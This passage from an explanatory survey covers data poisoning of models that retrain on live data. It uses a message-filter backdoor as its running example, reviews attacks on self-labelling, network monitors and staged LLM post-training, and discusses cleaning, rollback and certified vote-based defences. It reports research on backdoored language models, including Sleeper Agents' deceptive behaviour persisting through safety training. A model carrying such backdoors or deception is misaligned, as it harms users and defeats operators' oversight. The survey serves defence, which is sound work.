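An operator who refills the trusted set usually has to start from live data, and checking each example slowly is expensive. Suppose the company picks 10,000 of its 90,000 live messages at random and reviews them quickly. On average, that sample includes between five and six of the 50 poisoned messages. If the reviewers miss 11% of them, as the inspectors did when both image and label had changed, there is about a 45% chance that at least one gets into the trusted set. If the attacker puts the phrase into legitimate, correctly labeled mail and the reviewers miss 86%, nearly five get in on average.

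Another shortcut is to trust long-standing users. The company might add every report from an account with a year of accurate reports to the trusted set, without reading the messages. An attacker who waits a year, or takes over an old account, gets 81 times the influence per message at α = 0.9. Waiting slows the attack, but the attacker gains much more influence than a good record would ordinarily bring. The company could instead use an account's record only to decide which messages to review first.

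The third shortcut is to accept the model's own labels. It needs no reviewers or users, and researchers have studied it in much more detail.

### Poisoning through the model's own labels

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one. The operator has usually checked the labelled set, so it serves as the trusted set. The model predicts labels for the unlabelled set and trains on those predictions, often only where its confidence is high. The total loss is typically the labelled loss plus λ times the unlabelled loss, which is equivalent to a trusted weight of 1/(1 + λ).

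Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker can make a semi-supervised model train itself on a wrong label. The attacker starts with an example that the model will label correctly and adds a chain of slightly different examples that leads to the one the attacker wants mislabeled.

Suppose the message filter trains on its own label only when it is at least 95% confident. It is 99% confident about messages it has trained on, and each small change in wording lowers its confidence by two percentage points. It is therefore only 79% confident that a fake invoice ten changes away from a real one is legitimate, so it doesn't train on it. The attacker instead sends ten messages, each one change further from the real invoice than the last. The filter labels the first as legitimate with 97% confidence and trains on it. Its confidence then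 rises to 99% for that message and 97% for the second, so it trains on the second too. This continues until the filter labels the tenth message, the fake invoice, as legitimate and trains on it.

Carlini did this with pictures that gradually fade from a starting image into the target. In one run, the model recognised the starting image after about ten passes through the data and gave the target the attacker's label after about 80. Gaps in the sequence could stop the attack. With the same number of poisoned images, it succeeded in seven of eight trials with the best spacing and in none when too few images were close to the target.

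Across three datasets and three leading training methods, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when 0.1% of the unlabelled data was poisoned (about 50 images on CIFAR-10) and 91% of the time when 0.5% was poisoned. Each combination had only eight trials because training was slow.

More trusted data helped with some methods. This table gives the number of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 out of eight, with 0.1% poison:

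| Training method | 40 trusted labels | 250 trusted labels | 4,000 trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| UDA | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 7 |

On a collection of house numbers, 4,000 labels gave little or no extra protection with any of the three. More accurate training methods were generally easier to attack, perhaps because they learn more from unlabelled data. Carlini therefore doesn't expect better training methods to solve the problem.

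The main attack requires the attacker to know at least one labelled image. Without that knowledge, about half the attempts succeeded when 1% of the data was poisoned. A gradual fade between two photographs can look odd to a reviewer, so Carlini used an image generator to make more natural-looking chains of images. These worked in nine of ten trials, again with 1% of the data poisoned.

One of his experiments comes close to a retraining round. He trained a model on half of the unlabelled data and gave the attacker a copy. The attacker looked for an image that closely resembled the target and that the model already gave the label the attacker wanted, then poisoned the other half of the data with a short chain of images linking the two. When training resumed, the attack succeeded in eight of ten trials with 0.1% poison. Someone attacking the company's filter doesn't have a copy of it, but could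 search for similar messages by sending variations and seeing which reach the inbox.

### Carlini's defence and later work

Carlini's defence uses the fact that poisoned examples mostly influence each other. After every pass through the data, the operator records how the model's prediction for each unlabelled example has changed. If one example influences another, the prediction for the second should change in a similar way one pass later. The defence measures the squared difference between the two series of changes, so a small difference means strong influence. It averages this difference over each example's five closest matches.

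In a typical run, clean images averaged about 0.02, while every poisoned image was below 0.0002. The defence separated the two perfectly whenever the attack had worked. When the attack had failed, the defence still found all the poison but also flagged 0.1% of the clean images. The operator then removes the flagged images and retrains, which doubles the training time.

The clean images that came closest to removal were near-duplicates of each other. This could be a problem for a message filter, since newsletters and receipts often arrive in thousands of nearly identical copies. Carlini also expects later attacks to defeat the defence.

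His attack changes the answer for one chosen input. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, used the same weakness to plant backdoors. For example, they added a faint grid pattern to unlabelled pictures of horses. The model first learns to recognise horses and labels these pictures correctly. It then trains on those labels and learns to use the grid, which is an easier clue than the horse.

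When about 0.2% of the training data was poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time for most combinations of dataset and training method, but only about 50% to 57% of the time for four of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues also varied the size of the labelled set in several of these combinations, and the success rate stayed above 70%. Adding much more poison weakened the attack because the model then gave some of the poisoned pictures other labels.

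Defences designed for fully labelled data often need more labels than these systems have. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for semi-supervised learning that cut average attack success from 84.7% to 1.8%. The defence blurs the images, first trains the model on which classes an image does not belong to, and later blends unlabelled images with trusted ones so that the trigger appears with many different labels. A text filter could perhaps use the last two ideas, but blurring applies only to images.

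Retraining makes self-labelling riskier even without an attacker. According to *C-Score* (2026), a model's confidence can become an unreliable guide to label quality when unlabelled data no longer resembles the labelled data. Operators retrain because live data has changed in this way.

Some models now learn from each batch of inputs while making predictions on it. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies classifiers shared by hostile and ordinary users, where one user's poisoned inputs can cause errors for the others. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), a small share of poisoned inputs significantly reduced performance, and later normal inputs only partly restored it.

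Language models can do something similar by answering a question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error. There may be too few samples to reveal the model's usual answer, or that answer may be wrong. Taking more samples helps only with the first.

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained five small language models this way on maths questions mixed with harmful requests. The contamination was very heavy, with six harmful requests for every ten maths questions. Models that usually refused the harmful requests generally refused more often after training, and one that usually complied with a certain set of them complied even more often. All five improved less at maths than they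 did when trained without the harmful requests. Simple filtering didn't solve the problem.

### When the trusted set is too old

Even a trusted set with no poison can mislead the model if its labels are out of date. Suppose it includes 20 spam messages from a bulk-mailing service that only spammers used two years ago. Schools and sports clubs have since started using the service, and 400 users correctly mark its newsletters as legitimate. If the filter can't tell the new messages from the old ones, the probability it assigns to "legitimate" is that label's weighted share. This is 95% at α = 0.1, 69% at α = 0.5 and only 20% at α = 0.9. At α = 0.9, it would take more than 1,620 correct reports to outweigh the 20 old labels.

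Testing the filter on the same trusted set would make this worse, because its correct answers about the newsletters would count as mistakes. The company might then reject an improved filter or treat the honest users as attackers.

Adding current examples to the trusted set isn't enough if the old ones remain. With 20 new, correctly labelled newsletters alongside the 20 old messages, the probability at α = 0.9 rises only to about 55%. The company has to relabel or remove the old examples, which is easier if it records when someone last checked each one.

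Relabelling all 10,000 trusted messages once would take 500 days at 20 messages a day, the pace one engineer described to Shankar and colleagues. Phishing can change a lot in that time, so the company might recheck the fastest-changing categories more often and stable ones, such as receipts, less often. If it saves time by accepting quick reviews or the filter's own labels, attackers can poison the trusted set in the same ways as before.

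## How does poison return after a model has been cleaned?

Poison can return through old logs, new messages from the attacker, labels or text that the poisoned model produced, and parameters that the cleaning didn't fully repair. Restoring an older model deals only with the parameters, so an operator also has to roll back the data and prepare for the attacker to try again. Researchers have tested few of the measures for this.

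### Four ways back in

Restoring an older filter leaves the 50 "harbour ledger" messages in storage, so the next round of retraining can bring the backdoor back. Copies of them may also have reached the trusted set or the test set.

Even if the company deletes every copy, the attacker can send more. When spam containing the phrase stops getting through, the attacker can infer that the company has cleaned the filter, then switch to a different phrase.

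The poisoned filter may also have created new poison. Suppose the attacker used the backdoor to deliver 1,000 spam messages in the three weeks before the company discovered it. Users reported 200 of them, and the company kept the filter's label, "legitimate", for the other 800. Even if the company deletes the original 50 messages, 80% of the remaining examples with the phrase have the wrong label. A new filter that can't otherwise tell these messages apart would give them an 80% chance of being legitimate. Text that a language model generates is harder to check. Draganov and colleagues found that a model's preference could pass to another model through answers that never visibly mentioned it.

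The last route is through the parameters. If the company starts each week's training from the previous week's filter, every version since the first poisoned message may contain the backdoor. Restoring the version from one week before the discovery would then bring back a backdoored filter.

| Route | Does training from scratch block it? | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored messages | No | Delete the poisoned messages and all copies of them |
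| New messages from the attacker | No | Screen new data and limit each source's influence |
| Labels or text from the poisoned model | No | Relabel or delete what the model produced while poisoned |
| Affected parameters | Yes | Otherwise, restart from a version older than the first poisoned message |

When a filter is trained from scratch instead of from the current model, messages that the company has deleted can't influence it directly. Training from scratch costs more, though, and doesn't remove poison that is still in the data. For a language model, starting again usually means returning to a pretrained model, because repeating the initial training is so expensive. The pretrained model may already be poisoned. A backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in a model's initial training text sometimes still worked after three further stages of training on clean data.

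Old poison can also affect a model trained from scratch if the previous model selects the new one's training data. Researchers demonstrated this on network monitors in 2008 and 2009.

### Slow poisoning of a network monitor

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that monitors the links of an internet provider's main network for floods of hostile traffic. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a dataset. The detector splits each measurement into a part that those patterns explain and a remainder, and raises an alarm when the remainder is too large. Every week, the operator removes anything the detector flagged from the previous week's traffic and finds new patterns in the rest.

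Before flooding a victim along one route through the network, the attacker adds junk traffic to that route, mostly when it is already busy, to make its volume vary more. PCA fits its patterns to the largest variation, so one of them shifts towards that route. The flood then fits the pattern and leaves only a small remainder.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), an earlier abstract by the same team, reports results for Abilene, a research network with 12 sites. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of simulated floods. This miss rate doubled after one week of junk traffic that raised the volume on the affected links by an average of 4%, and it rose to 24% when the volume increased by 10%. In the 2009 paper, an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38% with a 10% increase in volume. A 90%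 miss rate required an increase of about 30%, which the researchers thought an operator would probably notice.

In the gradual version, called Boiling Frog, the attacker starts with a small amount of junk traffic and adds more each week. The operator trains a new detector from scratch each week, but first uses the previous week's detector to filter the training data. That detector is already slightly poisoned, so it misses some junk that a clean one would have flagged, and the new detector is trained on that junk. When the volume grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection.

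In the 2009 paper, Rubinstein and colleagues tested gradual poisoning on simulated traffic because the real traffic changed too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently. The simulated traffic had no such drift, which should have made detection easier. The attack's performance on a network with strong natural drift is less clear.

Their defence changed how the detector measures variation. Ordinary PCA uses the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can change greatly. The replacement uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. For the readings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Replacing the 5 with 500 raises the standard deviation to 222 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. Moderate poisoning brought the original detector close to random guessing. Poisoning had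 little effect on the detector that used the new measure and a similarly robust alarm threshold. The defence suits attacks that create unusual values, so it wouldn't obviously help against 50 messages of ordinary length and wording.

Later results on neural networks are mixed. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports that a type of neural network detector used to monitor industrial plants resisted poisoning despite periodic retraining. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* proposes two algorithms to poison detectors of this general kind. Whether poisoning succeeds may therefore depend heavily on the detector and on how the attacker generates the data.

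An attack can also build up while the model's accuracy stays within a normal range. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021), the attacker first makes the model more sensitive to a particular batch of data. That batch then makes accuracy collapse before anyone monitoring it can stop the training.

### Why last week's model is a poor reference

An operator who compares each new model only with the previous one can approve a large change in small steps. Let θ₀ be the parameters of a model that the company has vetted, and θₖ the parameters after k retraining rounds. If the company rejects any model that is more than a distance D from its predecessor, then

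‖θₖ − θ₀‖ ≤ ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ + ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + … + ‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖ ≤ kD.

An attacker who pushes in the same direction every week can move the model by the full kD, or 52D in a year of weekly rounds. If the company measures from the vetted model instead, it accepts a new version only when

‖θₖ − θ₀‖ ≤ D.

This limit doesn't change with the number of rounds. The same reasoning applies to test scores. A rule that lets accuracy fall by 0.2 percentage points a week allows a fall of 10.4 points in a year. Requiring every new model to score within 0.2 points of the vetted model keeps the total fall to 0.2 points.

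In the simple word-score filter from earlier, spam containing "harbour ledger" gets through if the phrase scores above 4. An attacker who raises the score by 0.5 a week succeeds in the ninth week, although no weekly change looks large. A fixed limit of 0.5 on each score would stop this attack, but it would also stop the filter from learning much about a new scam, which is the reason for retraining. The company would therefore have to update its reference periodically. If it did so every quarter, the total movement could reach 4D in a year, and the company would have to vet each new reference as carefully as the first.

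A limit on the overall distance is weaker than a limit on each score. If an ordinary update moves the scores of 10,000 words by 0.1 each, the total distance is √(10,000 × 0.1²), or 10. The backdoor requires moving a single score by just over 4. A limit loose enough for ordinary retraining therefore allows the whole backdoor, even when the company measures from a fixed reference.

Limiting what the attacker can send may work better for some simple detectors. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds for a detector that compares new data with a moving centre of past data. An unconstrained attacker can poison this detector effectively, but restrictions such as limiting the attacker's control over the traffic can make the attack arbitrarily difficult.

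### Telling poison from honest change

Slow poisoning is hard to spot partly because legitimate new data also looks unfamiliar. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in intrusion detectors. Operators use drift detection to find unfamiliar samples, then retrain on them. A poisoned sample may look like drift and so enter the training data. If its label is correct, it may not raise the error rate that many drift detectors monitor.

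Their experiments used clean-label poisoning, with the trigger only in correctly labelled harmless samples.

The proposed defence adds random noise to each sample at several strengths and records the model's average raw score for "malicious". If m₀ is the score without noise and m is the average with noise, the measure is

|m − m₀| / |m₀| × 100%.

Yudin and colleagues expected noise to affect poisoned samples most, because damaging the trigger can reverse the model's decision. They expected it to affect honest but unfamiliar samples less, and familiar samples least. Their preliminary results, on network traffic and Android software, showed strong differences between poisoned and drifted samples. CADE, an existing drift detector, separated poisoned samples from the rest less accurately than their method did.

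The method assumes that the model already has the backdoor. A clean model doesn't react to the trigger, so adding noise to a newly arrived poisoned sample wouldn't cause the same reversal. After a clean-up, the restored filter no longer reacts to "harbour ledger", so the method wouldn't work on it. The company could keep the backdoored filter offline and use it to screen new messages for the old trigger. Yudin and colleagues didn't test that use, and the random noise would have to be adapted for text.

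### Poison spread over several training stages

Language models often go through several stages of training, with data from different suppliers, so one stage can reinforce poison from another. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, discussed earlier for its clean DPO result, tested this on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing harmful requests. The attacker added the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to some of those requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. In the next stage, the attacker swapped the preferred and rejected responses whenever the sentence appeared.

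The results for the smallest model were as follows. The percentages in the left-hand column are shares of the 4,500 refusals, and those in the middle column are shares of the response pairs.

| Poison in fine-tuning | Poison in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The researchers treat the split attack and 1.5% poison in DPO alone as having the same budget, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Half a percent of the refusals is about 22 examples, whereas half a percent of the comparisons was 212 in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, which used the same collection of human feedback. If the comparison dataset was the same size here, the split attack needed about 450 poisoned examples and the DPO attack about 640. Spreading the poison may therefore help the attacker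 even more than the researchers claim.

The combination mattered more when the second stage used PPO, a method for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on its own, and the same was true of poisoning the fine-tuning data. Together they produced a working backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest one. An operator who tested each supplier's data separately could miss this attack.

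The paper concludes that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Most of the evidence is indirect. The researchers started from the same backdoored model and compared a clean second stage with a poisoned one. The comparison shows that old poison makes new poison more effective, but not that a model relapses after completing a clean stage.

A three-stage experiment on Llama-3 8B tested relapse more directly. The researchers fine-tuned the model on poisoned data, ran a clean round of DPO, and then poisoned 5% of the reward model's data for PPO. The backdoor did not return, so the clean stage gave some protection, although PPO was also the hardest stage to poison. A backdoor planted during DPO did survive into PPO.

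How much a returning attacker benefits may also depend on reusing the same trigger. When two attackers used different triggers at different stages, each trigger worked mostly independently of the other. On a clean reward model's scale, where lower scores indicate more harmful answers, answers averaged 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger.

### Does cleaning remove the backdoor?

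Further training can leave a backdoor in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively and found that the behaviour could persist through safety training. Souly and colleagues later saw backdoors fade under clean training, sometimes slowly. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model survived three passes of clean training after three passes on poisoned data. It also survived when the researchers mixed new clean data with the original dataset, as an operator who reuses old logs might do.

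Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, tested a cleaning method that combines two models. The user trains a second model on about a tenth of the original data, all of it clean, and merges its parameters with those of the backdoored model. The simplest version takes a weighted average:

θ_merged = t × θ_clean + (1 − t) × θ_backdoored.

By default, Lethe uses a curved path between the two models instead of a straight one. It also adds neutral dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

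Merging accounted for most of the drop in attack success. In one test on Llama-2, a backdoor that needed several trigger words at once succeeded every time before cleaning. Merging alone reduced its success rate to 12.9%, definitions alone to 98.2%, and both together to 3.1%. Across all the classification tests, the rate after cleaning was below 7%. The highest rate in any test was 16%, for a chatbot attack that used whole topics as triggers. When attackers designed their backdoor to resist merging, 8.6% to 15.3% of attempts still succeeded.

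The experiments also show that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data can be unreliable. On film reviews, it removed one backdoor from Llama-2 completely but left another working 100% of the time. So an operator who has tested fine-tuning against one attack can't assume it will work against another.

Lethe defends against a hostile contractor who controls the whole training process, a stronger attacker than a user who sends messages. It also needs a clean pretrained model. A company that retrains every week could use a version from before the attack, but if it also has clean data, it could retrain from that version instead. Merging is more useful when the company wants to keep what the model has learned since then.

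A cleaned model can have a low attack success rate and still be easy to poison again. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) trained cleaned models on new poisoned examples. As few as 50 restored a high attack success rate in models cleaned with existing methods. The attack returned substantially more slowly in models cleaned with the paper's own method, OrthoPurify. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) similarly reports that most of the methods it compared gave image classifiers only "superficial safety". Its new method kept the average attack success rate after reactivation to 12.48%.

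OrthoPurify and *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) both try to remove the internal direction that carries the backdoor. If **d** is a direction of length 1 and W is a matrix of the model's weights, the basic operation is

W′ = W − **dd**ᵀW.

After the change, the layer can no longer produce output along **d**. Backdoor directions can overlap with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so NEEDLE preserves four refusal directions while removing the backdoor. The NEEDLE paper concludes that earlier defences haven't removed backdoors consistently across models and attacks.

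Two other papers report conflicting results for a method in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to forget it, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments, and the forgetting step removed almost all the rest. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which studied the search component of an AI agent, the success rate of the defender's backdoor reached 100% and then fell to 0%, but the original backdoor survived. The disappearance of a planted backdoor therefore doesn't prove that an unknown one is gone.

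The message-filter company could run a relearning test before releasing a cleaned filter. It would train a copy of the cleaned filter and a filter that was never poisoned on the same few "harbour ledger" messages. If the cleaned filter learned the backdoor faster, some of the old backdoor probably remained. The test requires a known trigger, so it can't rule out other backdoors.

### Rolling back the data as well as the model

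The NCSC advises operators who use continual learning to track changes to the model and its data, so that they can trace an attack to its source and roll back after collecting poisoned or mislabelled data. For the message-filter company, a useful record would link each filter to the messages it trained on, the source of every message and label, and the earlier filter it was built from. The company could then find the first poisoned message, restore a filter trained before that message arrived, and delete or relabel everything the affected filters had labelled.

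Deleting only the messages that contain "harbour ledger" would miss poisoned messages with another trigger. Deleting all three weeks of live data is safer, but it also discards thousands of honest reports. The company could instead hold the data out of training and return messages after review. In any case, it should keep a separate copy for the investigation, since the NCSC wants operators to keep enough log data to investigate an attack they discover late.

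Records can be wrong or incomplete, and someone could replace a model file without touching the training data. *AI Integrity* therefore recommends signing each saved version of a model and checking its origin at every stage. A signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the company signed it, but the model could already have been poisoned by then.

For release tests, the NCSC suggests having a person check any update that differs too much from "the original or previous update". Comparing with the previous version can reveal a sudden attack, but as the arithmetic above shows, only comparing with the original limits the total change across rounds. The company could do both, and permanently add spam containing "harbour ledger" to its tests. An update that restored this backdoor would then fail before release, though one with a new trigger could still pass.

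General quality tests may detect poisoning too late. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), a language model under continued poisoning began naming Marseille as the capital of France before its writing deteriorated, and it kept doing so as the writing got worse. A release test should therefore check specific answers that an attacker might want to change, as well as overall quality.

The NCSC also suggests running updated models in an isolated environment or releasing them to small groups first. Another option is to train locally, so that one user's data changes only that user's copy. This would stop one account from planting a backdoor in everyone's filter, but the company would lose the benefit of learning from all its users. An attacker could also still send poisoned messages to a particular person.

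The company could also wait four weeks before training on any message and delete messages from accounts it catches in the meantime. This helps only if the company can detect the attacker by some means other than the backdoor, because the filter has no backdoor until it trains on the poison. The delay also leaves the filter four weeks behind new scams. As a compromise, the company could use recent reports immediately in a temporary block list and train on them later.

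Researchers have tested some of these measures, namely robust statistics, noise checks and methods for cleaning a model, and have measured how quickly some cleaned models relearn a backdoor. The NCSC's advice on records, rollback and release checks is reasonable engineering practice, but it includes no measurements of how well these steps stop poison from returning. It also doesn't specifically cover reinforcement learning, which Cursor and OpenAI have used with live feedback. None of the experiments described here tested a full recovery, in which the operator restores the model, removes the affected data and continues retraining while the attacker sends more poison.

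## Can any method guarantee a limit on what live data can do?

Some methods can guarantee a limit, and a few of these limits cover backdoors as well as ordinary errors. But most of the guarantees hold only for a small amount of poison, and the methods lower accuracy, need more computing or slow down learning from honest users. A guarantee means a proof that if at most k examples or users are hostile, a particular prediction can't change, or an error can't rise by more than a stated amount, whatever the attacker sends. The limits from a fixed weight are also guarantees, but they apply only to the loss on the trusted set and, for some simple models, to the parameters.

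### Why stopping known attacks isn't enough

A defence can stop every attack that researchers have tried and still fail against the next one. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed this for data sanitization, which removes unusual examples before training. Of the five filters studied, two measured an example's distance from the centre of its class. The other three measured its distance from its nearest neighbours, how badly a first model fitted it, and how far it departed from the main patterns in the data.

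"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" presents three new attacks that get past filters meant to remove poisoned training data. None of the existing attacks it tested did. By adding 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised a linear spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

The attacks placed poisoned examples close together, so each had near neighbours and looked normal. For filters based on averages, the researchers searched for the most harmful examples that stayed within the filter's cut-offs. In one attack, they first chose parameters that would fit the training data well but do badly on new data, then worked out which poisoned examples would lead training to those parameters. Such examples can have a low loss, so a filter that removes high-loss examples keeps them.

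The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, which is more than most spammers would know. Koh and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty on large parameters can make such attacks more damaging, although a penalty could block the "harbour ledger" backdoor in the word-score filter. A defence against one attack may therefore make another more damaging.

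### A vote among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a method whose guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses the poison. The operator splits the training data into slices, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions on every new input by vote. Each training example belongs to only one slice, so adding a poisoned example can change at most one vote.

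Suppose the message-filter company trains 100 filters this way, and 60 of them call a certain message spam while 40 call it legitimate. Nine poisoned examples can switch at most nine votes, which leaves spam ahead by 51 to 49. A tenth could produce a tie. In general, the result survives

k = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2

poisoned examples, rounded down, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't.

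The proof requires that the same slice always produce the same model, so the operator has to fix the order of the data and the random choices made in training. It also requires that the rule assigning an example to a slice depend only on that example. Otherwise, one new message could move many others into different slices and affect many votes. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version may leave one slice and the new version may enter another. Someone who can only send new messages makes one change per message.

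Levine and Feizi measured how much poison the vote could withstand on three image datasets. The last column gives the number of examples that could be added or removed while the vote stayed correct and provably unchanged for half of the test images.

| Training data | Number of models | Accuracy without poison | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
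| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models gives more votes, but each model learns from less data. With 50 models, each trains on about 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and is right only 56% of the time on its own. The nine changes amount to 0.018% of the training set, less than the 0.05% of the company's messages that contain "harbour ledger". Training takes fairly little compute because each example goes to only one model. Training all 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, but every prediction requires running all 50.

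Accuracy falls much less if the models can share data that the attacker can't change. When the attacker could alter only labels, Levine and Feizi let every model learn from all the unlabelled photographs and split only the labels. A vote of 1,000 models reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels. The company could likewise give all 10,000 trusted messages to every filter and split only the live ones. The proof would still hold, since each live message would affect only one filter, but the company would have to test how accurate the filters were.

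Unlike most defences described so far, the vote limits backdoors even if the operator doesn't know the trigger, because the proof applies to any input. Suppose the company has 250 filters and, without poison, 200 of them would block a certain spam message containing "harbour ledger". The 50 poisoned messages can switch at most 50 votes, so at least 150 filters still block it. But the company has to calculate the guarantee for the message that contains the phrase, because even a large majority on the same message without the phrase doesn't show how the filters would vote on the version with it.

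These figures are pessimistic because the proof assumes one poisoned example can make a model give any answer. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses information from inside the models to calculate the worst effect that changed labels could have on the vote.

### Votes on what a language model writes

A language model chooses one token after another, so changing an early token can change everything that follows. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted the vote to this problem in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. The models can vote on each token before any of them continues, or each can write a short phrase that counts as its vote. Voting on phrases is faster, but the vote splits when models word the same answer differently.

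Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how much poison an attacker would need to produce a particular harmful output, which is often more than it takes to change the output at all. Suppose 100 models vote on which program an AI agent should run. Program A gets 60 votes, B gets 40 and a harmful program C gets none. Ten poisoned examples could tie A and B. For C to beat both, the attacker has to switch at least 34 votes to it, 27 from A and seven from B, which leaves A and B with 33 each.

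In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of an agent calling software tools among 500 copies of a language model with one billion parameters. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent choose a different valid call. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. Training took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but running the 500 copies one after another raised the time per answer from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel on enough processors would remove the delay but cost much more.

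Retraining only the last three layers of each copy made answers about six times faster, but it lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

The guarantees were weaker for DPO. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of each of three models on human preferences. With one poisoned pair, the basic vote guaranteed that an average of about six tokens at the start of a response would stay the same. With nine poisoned pairs, it guaranteed an average of half a token or less. A variant with a run-off between the top two choices did better.

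The vote can help even when there is more poison than the guarantee covers. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data with an existing attack that makes a model mention a chosen company, person or topic. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and at most 5.7% against the vote. Ghitu and Wicker still list triggered backdoors as an open problem for language models.

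### Limits based on when poison arrives

A guarantee that holds only up to a certain number of poisoned examples is of little use if the attacker can easily send more. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead measures an attack by how long it lasts. The operator trains a separate model on each period's data and takes a vote among the latest models. An attacker who is active for one period can affect only that period's model, even with unlimited poisoned examples.

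Suppose the company keeps its last 24 weekly filters, and without an attack they would vote 18 to 6 that a message is spam. An attack that began five weeks ago can have corrupted only the five newest filters. Even if it switches all five votes from spam to not spam, the filters still label the message spam, 13 to 11. An attack that began six weeks ago could produce a tie.

Wang and Feizi tested this by having models name the section of each of 191,939 news headlines published over 71 months. A vote of 24 monthly models withstood attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier for a sizable share of the headlines. If the attack could have happened at any time, the vote withstood attacks lasting up to 6–9 months. The vote was only slightly less accurate than a single model trained on the latest month, which was 54.1% accurate.

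The method adds little work for an operator that already retrains regularly, because each round requires only one new model. The models can also share most of their layers, which keeps prediction fairly fast. But each model must depend only on its own period's data. The guarantee fails if the company builds each filter from the previous week's filter. It also weakens if each filter trains on several weeks of messages. With four weeks of data per filter, a one-week attack can corrupt four filters.

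The limit also applies to honest users. If all 24 old filters let a new kind of scam through, it takes 13 weeks of correct reports to change the majority. Relying on old data was also a problem with the news data, where a model trained on the latest 12 months recognised only 26% of world-news headlines, compared with 59% for one trained on the latest month.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a single training example can affect the trained model. Researchers developed it to protect the privacy of individuals in the data, but the same limit applies to poisoned examples. A training method is ε-differentially private if changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. A lower ε means stronger protection.

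The standard method, which *From Models to Services* (2026) describes, changes how each training step uses gradients:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each example.
2. Shorten any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which researchers call clipping.
3. Combine the gradients, add random noise and update the model.

Clipping limits how much one example can change the model, and added noise makes it difficult to tell whether that example was in the training data.

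Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved that the protection weakens exponentially as the attacker adds poison. With k poisoned examples, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). Suppose that, because of the random noise in training, a filter trained without the poison has a 1% chance of delivering a certain spam message containing "harbour ledger". The table shows how high the poison could raise that chance.

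| ε | 1 poisoned message | 10 poisoned messages | 50 poisoned messages |
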